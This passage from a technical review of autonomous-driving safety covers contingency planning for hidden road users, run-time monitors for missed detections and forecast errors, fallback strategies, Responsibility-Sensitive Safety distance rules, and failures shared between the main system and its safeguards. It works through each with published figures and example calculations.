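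They also scored plans over eight seconds instead of four. Without branching, the longer window improved the collision score from 98.2 to 98.7 but lowered the comfort score from 92.7 to 89.0, because the vehicle braked earlier and more jerkily for distant events that might never happen. Adding branching to the eight-second window raised the comfort score to 94.3 but lowered the collision score to 98.3, so in this comparison branching made the ride smoother without clearly making it safer.

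### Road users out of sight

Ordinary forecasts cover only the agents that perception has reported. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) also accounts for vehicles that might be hidden. It accepts a move only if the move works in the expected future and still lets the ego vehicle stop safely in every other future it models.

In one simulation, a vehicle approaches the crest of a hill with a target speed of 15 m/s. Near the crest, its sensor range drops from 50 to 15 m. The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so stopping from 15 m/s takes 25.5 m, with 3 m covered during the delay and 22.5 m while braking. To stop within 15 m, it must first slow to about 11 m/s.

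A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time when a stationary car appeared beyond the crest. Nyberg and colleagues then added a safety filter, which checks each plan and brakes if the plan is unsafe. The filter prevented the collision, but it began emergency braking after about two seconds whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, the vehicle accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. The contingency planner slowed down in advance, so the filter never had to act.

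The comparison suggests that much needless hard braking happens because the planner doesn't anticipate its own safety filter. But it covers one lane and one crest, and it assumes that the vehicle correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues propose relaxing that assumption by treating a margin of the visible area as hidden. That might help at the edge of a parked van, but not with a car in plain view that the detector misses.

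### Monitors that look for missed objects

A run-time monitor operates alongside the driving system and estimates whether the system's output is reliable. Researchers often score monitors by AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for CenterPoint, a lidar detector. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activations over four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide. On nuScenes, its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame version. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more confident detections.

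About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. The last two columns of the table follow from that share and the published false-alarm rates.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it flags | All frames flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

At the 90% setting, a vehicle that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time, and four out of five alarms would be false. Many of the correct alarms would concern objects that made no difference to the drive. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a standalone safeguard.

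A monitor doesn't always have to raise an alarm after a single suspicious frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the car after nine missed detections in a row, and a crash becomes unavoidable after five more. A monitor here could wait for several suspicious frames, which would prevent many isolated false alarms. Waiting would help much less with a detector whose misses already come in long runs.

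Rules written by engineers have produced far fewer false alarms in simulation. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) checks that a camera-based detector reports any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate for such runs is probably below 3.6%. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures.

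Comparing that result with Yatbaz and colleagues' figures makes it look better than it is, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same requirement that the monitor checks, and their false-alarm figure covers only the easy runs. In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, so a rule about pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can supply the true class, but on the road the monitor would need another source for it.

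### Monitors that check forecasts and plans

A vehicle can also compare its earlier forecasts with what other road users then did. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, add up the evidence over time with the rule

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ).

Here Dₖ measures how much the latest block of forecast errors differs from the errors on familiar data, and ζ allows for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. If ζ is 0.3 and D is normally 0.2, W stays at zero. If D rises to 0.6 in an unfamiliar situation, W grows by 0.3 per block and passes a threshold of 1 in the fourth block. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm comes in the second block, but ordinary fluctuations will cause more false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*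 (2025) sets the threshold of a similar monitor according to the average time the vehicle should run before a false alarm.

When Guo and Su set their monitor to detect 95% of unfamiliar situations, its false-alarm rate was 24% on highway data, 31% on the mixed city traffic of nuScenes and 39% on ApolloScape, a dataset of less orderly city traffic. The best earlier method had rates of 36%, 43% and 51%. Forecast errors switch between low and high more often on busy streets, even in familiar situations, so the monitor is least reliable where the intentions of drivers and pedestrians are hardest to infer.

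Checking a forecast also takes time, because the full error of a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds. At 18 m/s, the ego vehicle would have covered 54 m by then, more than the distance to the car in the driveway. Checking only the first second of each forecast would be faster but would miss errors that grow later. This kind of monitor therefore seems better suited to detecting a snowstorm or an unfamiliar district than one driver's unexpected move.

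Researchers have tried to predict failures of end-to-end systems from their internal activations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on the planner VAD, counting a plan as a failure if its average distance from the human path exceeded 2 m. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning representation had an AUROC of 0.868. Another used only 24 numbers, covering the driving command, the vehicle's own state and the planned path, and reached 0.924. Adding the internal representation to those 24 numbers brought no statistically clear improvement.

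The second monitor succeeds partly because the planned path it uses also helps to define what counts as a failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other outcomes, including closeness to other agents and contact with the road edge, and again found no clear benefit from using the internal representation. This finding is useful for regulators and suppliers who lack access to a model's internals. But a monitor can score well from speed and planned path alone by recognising difficult manoeuvres, so a high score doesn't show that it detects when the planner has misread another driver.

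### After the alarm

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the vehicle can then do something safer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor meant to detect when the vehicle could no longer complete its route. Late or absent detection contributed to nine of the failures. Most failures occurred after the fallback controller had taken over, because it could not recover in dense traffic or on a tightly constrained route.

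*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a sequence of fallbacks. If the current planner produces an unusable path, the vehicle continues along its last good one. If that is no longer safe, it follows a fail-safe path that the software has checked against every position other vehicles could reach. The last resort is an emergency stop. The software doesn't check this stop, so its designers want it to be simple and independent of the surroundings. Stopping can be the wrong choice, as when Cruise's reflexive planner halted a vehicle partway through a left turn and an oncoming car hit it.

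How hard the vehicle should brake depends on how reliable the alarm is and how much time is left. Delaying the response, as Uber did by suppressing emergency braking, leaves less room when an alarm is real. A milder, earlier response is usually better. In the driveway example, one second of braking at 2 m/s² is enough to keep a stop possible, and a driver behind can easily match it. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues recommend that a system assess how severe a change in conditions is before it triggers a fallback. A gentle response requires an early alarm, though, because the vehicle travels 9 m during every half-second of delay at 18 m/s.

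### Rules for the worst case

A worst-case rule needs no forecast of what another driver will probably do. Its designers set limits on what the driver could do, and the ego vehicle has to stay safe against everything within those limits. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For a vehicle following another, RSS requires a distance of at least

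d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)).

The ego vehicle's speed is v, and the lead car's is v_L. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the lead car brakes at up to b_L. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and b_L = 8 m/s², the required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

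This covers any braking by the lead driver up to 8 m/s², expected or not. But the formula depends on measured speeds. If perception overestimates the lead car's speed by 2 m/s, the required distance falls to 35.1 m. In the worst case the formula allows for, an ego vehicle at that distance would hit the stopped lead car at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). An error in the measured gap makes the actual following distance wrong by the same amount, and if perception misses the lead car altogether, the rule requires no distance.

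The assumed limits determine how cautious the vehicle is. With b = 7 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance drops from 40.4 to 16.8 m. A distance of 40.4 m is a two-second gap, which many drivers in dense traffic would merge into. Each merge would make the gap too short again, and the ego vehicle would have to slow down. A distance of 16.8 m avoids much of this but is unsafe on a wet road where the vehicle can't brake at 7 m/s².

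Planning for the worst case restricts a vehicle more when paths cross. A car creeping out of a driveway at 1 m/s that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could stop within two seconds or travel up to 8 m, far enough to cross two lanes. A vehicle that allowed for that whole range would slow down for almost every occupied driveway. Designers therefore usually assume that others obey traffic rules. Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey them, so it would not cover someone speeding straight on from a turning lane, as the driver did in Cruise's 2022 crash.

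### Control when detection comes and goes

Yan and colleagues proved a stability condition for intermittent detection, assuming that detection switches on and off at random with known, fixed rates. Their example considers the errors in distance and relative speed when a vehicle follows another car. The controller multiplies each noisy measurement by a gain that depends on whether perception is detecting the car.

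The vehicle is stable if there are positive definite matrices P(0) and P(1) for which

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0 for i = 0 and i = 1.

Here A(i) describes how the controlled vehicle's errors change in state i, and xᵀP(i)x measures the size of those errors. If we ignore noise, the condition makes this measure shrink on average, taking switches between states into account.

Yan and colleagues used an extended version of this condition to design a controller, then compared it in simulation with three others: IDM, a rule-based controller and a learned controller. When detection gaps averaged a quarter of a second and covered about 11% of the time, all four followed the lead car stably. In the hardest test, gaps of the same average length covered about 43% of the time and the lead car kept changing speed. Only the new controller remained stable in that test, and the paper reports collisions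 in runs using the other controllers.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real switching rates and noise levels vary with weather, traffic and light, and that their model leaves out lasting bias. The controller also uses a different gain when detection fails, so it needs a signal that the car has been missed. Detectors often give no such signal, which is why the monitors described above exist. A detector that misses a car also normally reports neither its distance nor its relative speed, but the model removes only the distance and keeps a noisier measurement of relative speed. With that measurement, a vehicle can still match the other car's speed and keep the gap roughly constant.

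Even within the model, stability doesn't rule out a crash, because it only bounds the average squared error. If the target gap is 5 m and the average squared distance error is 1 m², the chance of an error of 5 m or more at any given moment can be as high as 4%. The actual chance may be much lower, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

### When the safeguard shares the error

Most of these safeguards use the same list of objects as the planner. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, a contingency planner creates no branch for the pedestrian, a worst-case rule requires no distance from them, and a forecast monitor has no forecast to check. The monitor also checks forecasts against later perception, so a forecast can appear correct if the tracker keeps placing a car in the wrong lane.

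A safeguard with separate perception can catch such errors, but only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If half of each detector's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as darkness or a parked van, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 200 cases, 50 times as often.

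*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares different perception models and another that flags unfamiliar objects or behaviour. An alarm is meant to switch the vehicle to a separate fallback that doesn't use AI. The monitors worked in a first, qualitative evaluation, but the developers tested them separately and had not yet validated the switch. *Check Your Blind Spots* uses its hypothetical objects to choose which parts of the camera image to examine more closely, but a closer look won't reveal a pedestrian in a part that glare has blanked out.

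A second detector also brings back needless braking. If the vehicle brakes whenever either detector reports an obstacle, it brakes for the phantom objects of both. If it brakes only when they agree, it avoids braking for most phantoms, but it ignores any pedestrian that either detector misses. With the figures above, that would happen in about 1.5% of cases, more often than with one detector alone.
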